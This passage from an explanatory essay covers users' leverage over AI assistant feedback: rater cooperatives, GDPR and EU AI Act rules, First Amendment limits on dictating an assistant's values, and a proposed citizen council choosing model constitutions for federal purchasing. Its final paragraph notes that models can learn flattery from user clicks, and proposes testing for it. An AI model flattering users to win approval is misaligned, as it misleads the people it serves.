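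A cooperative's bargaining power would depend on how easily the developer could get similar feedback elsewhere. The developer has little need to buy ratings of common questions, because users already supply them for free under its terms of service. Nurses or speakers of a language with few raters would be in a stronger position, because their judgement is harder to replace. There seems to be no public example of a cooperative negotiating with a major developer over feedback on an assistant.

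### What the law allows

No law in force appears to give users a collective say over how developers train on their feedback, but data protection law gives individuals some control. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can withdraw consent, ask a company to delete their personal data, or object when the company cites its own legitimate interests as the legal basis for using the data. A company can override an objection if it has compelling grounds, and the regulation doesn't cover data that can no longer identify anyone. Deleting a rating also doesn't remove its effect on a model that has already been trained on it.

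The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template in which they must state whether they trained on users' interactions. They don't have to disclose how much weight they give a thumbs-up. These rules help people who want to keep their data out of training. But withdrawing data, like a data strike, doesn't help people who want a different assistant.

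In the United States, a law that dictated an assistant's values could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue that documents like Claude's constitution express their authors' values, so the government would usually need a very strong justification to rewrite them. It has more freedom to require factual disclosures, regulate conduct and decide what to buy.

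Part of McMullan and Frazier's argument may apply to users' rights over feedback, though they don't discuss those rights. They think a bare instruction to maximise engagement expresses little about a company's values and so has a much weaker claim to legal protection. If so, a limit on training for engagement might survive a legal challenge more easily than a list of opinions an assistant must hold. A requirement that developers publish how they weight feedback could be easier still to defend, since it would be a factual disclosure.

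Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes using the government's purchasing power. A council of 100 randomly chosen citizens would spend three months learning about AI and then select three constitutions from submissions by developers, researchers and members of the public. Each public submission would need 100,000 signatures. Developers could ignore the council's choices only by giving up federal contracts that required one of the three.

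Unlike the participants in the company exercises, the council would have the final say over its list. It would also consider whole sets of rules, with time to learn about their consequences. But developers wouldn't have to use those rules for models they sell to the public, and Frazier only expects many private customers to prefer models that meet the government's standard. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test how models trained under each constitution perform. Those tests would have to look for flattery and other habits that come from user feedback, because a model trained on the council's rules can still learn from millions of clicks to please users.
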